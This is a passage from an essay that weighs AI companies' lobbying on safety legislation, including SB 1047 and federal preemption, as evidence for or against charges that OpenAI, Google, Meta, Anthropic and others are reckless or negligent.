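The drafting history of bills would be better evidence of companies' lobbying than their speeches are, because a company that praises safety rules in public may ask legislators to remove the enforcement clauses. In 2024 Anthropic asked California for weaker enforcement, but it did so in an open letter, which gave critics a chance to object. Legislatures could require companies to publish every amendment they request and to state who would choose and pay the evaluators under each one.

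The same scrutiny should apply to companies that oppose regulation. A company that objects to how a bill is drafted should be able to name a binding rule it would accept, and one that says safety is a federal matter should support a federal safety law. OpenAI named such a rule in 2023, but in 2025 it asked the federal government to override state laws and offered only voluntary cooperation in return. Huang says no new laws are needed.

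### Does lobbying make the charge of recklessness stronger?

Opposing a bill is not reckless in itself, and some critics of SB 1047 had no stake in any AI company. But lobbying can weaken a company's defense against the charge of recklessness. A company can't blame competition for its pace while fighting rules that would also bind its rivals. And if it knows its work is dangerous, obstructing an easy precaution is evidence that it is disregarding the risk.

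On that reasoning, the record counts most against OpenAI. Its leaders warned of extinction and asked for licensing in 2023, so they understood both the danger and a possible remedy. They then spent about two years resisting binding state rules without securing, or consistently seeking, a binding federal one. OpenAI has since supported mandatory rules, which counts in its favor, but it may not keep supporting them once Congress starts to write a bill. Google's record counts against it for similar reasons, since it also opposed SB 1047 and sought an override, and Hassabis had signed the same warning about extinction.

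Meta has resisted limits more consistently than any other developer. Zuckerberg doesn't blame competition for the company's pace, which would be hard to do given that record. He says no coordinated slowdown is necessary. Since he has not said that AI might kill everyone, Meta's lobbying supports a charge of negligence better than one of recklessness.

The charge does not fit Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz well, because they supply and finance AI developers more than they develop AI themselves, and their leaders deny that the danger is real. They may still have done as much as any developer to prevent limits. xAI's position on the bills counts slightly in its favour, but Musk's donations count against it.

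Anthropic's lobbying slightly weakens the charge that it is reckless. The company has supported more safety laws than its rivals have, and has asked for rules that could stop its own releases. But a company can sincerely ask for such rules and still take unjustifiable risks while the government decides whether to adopt them.
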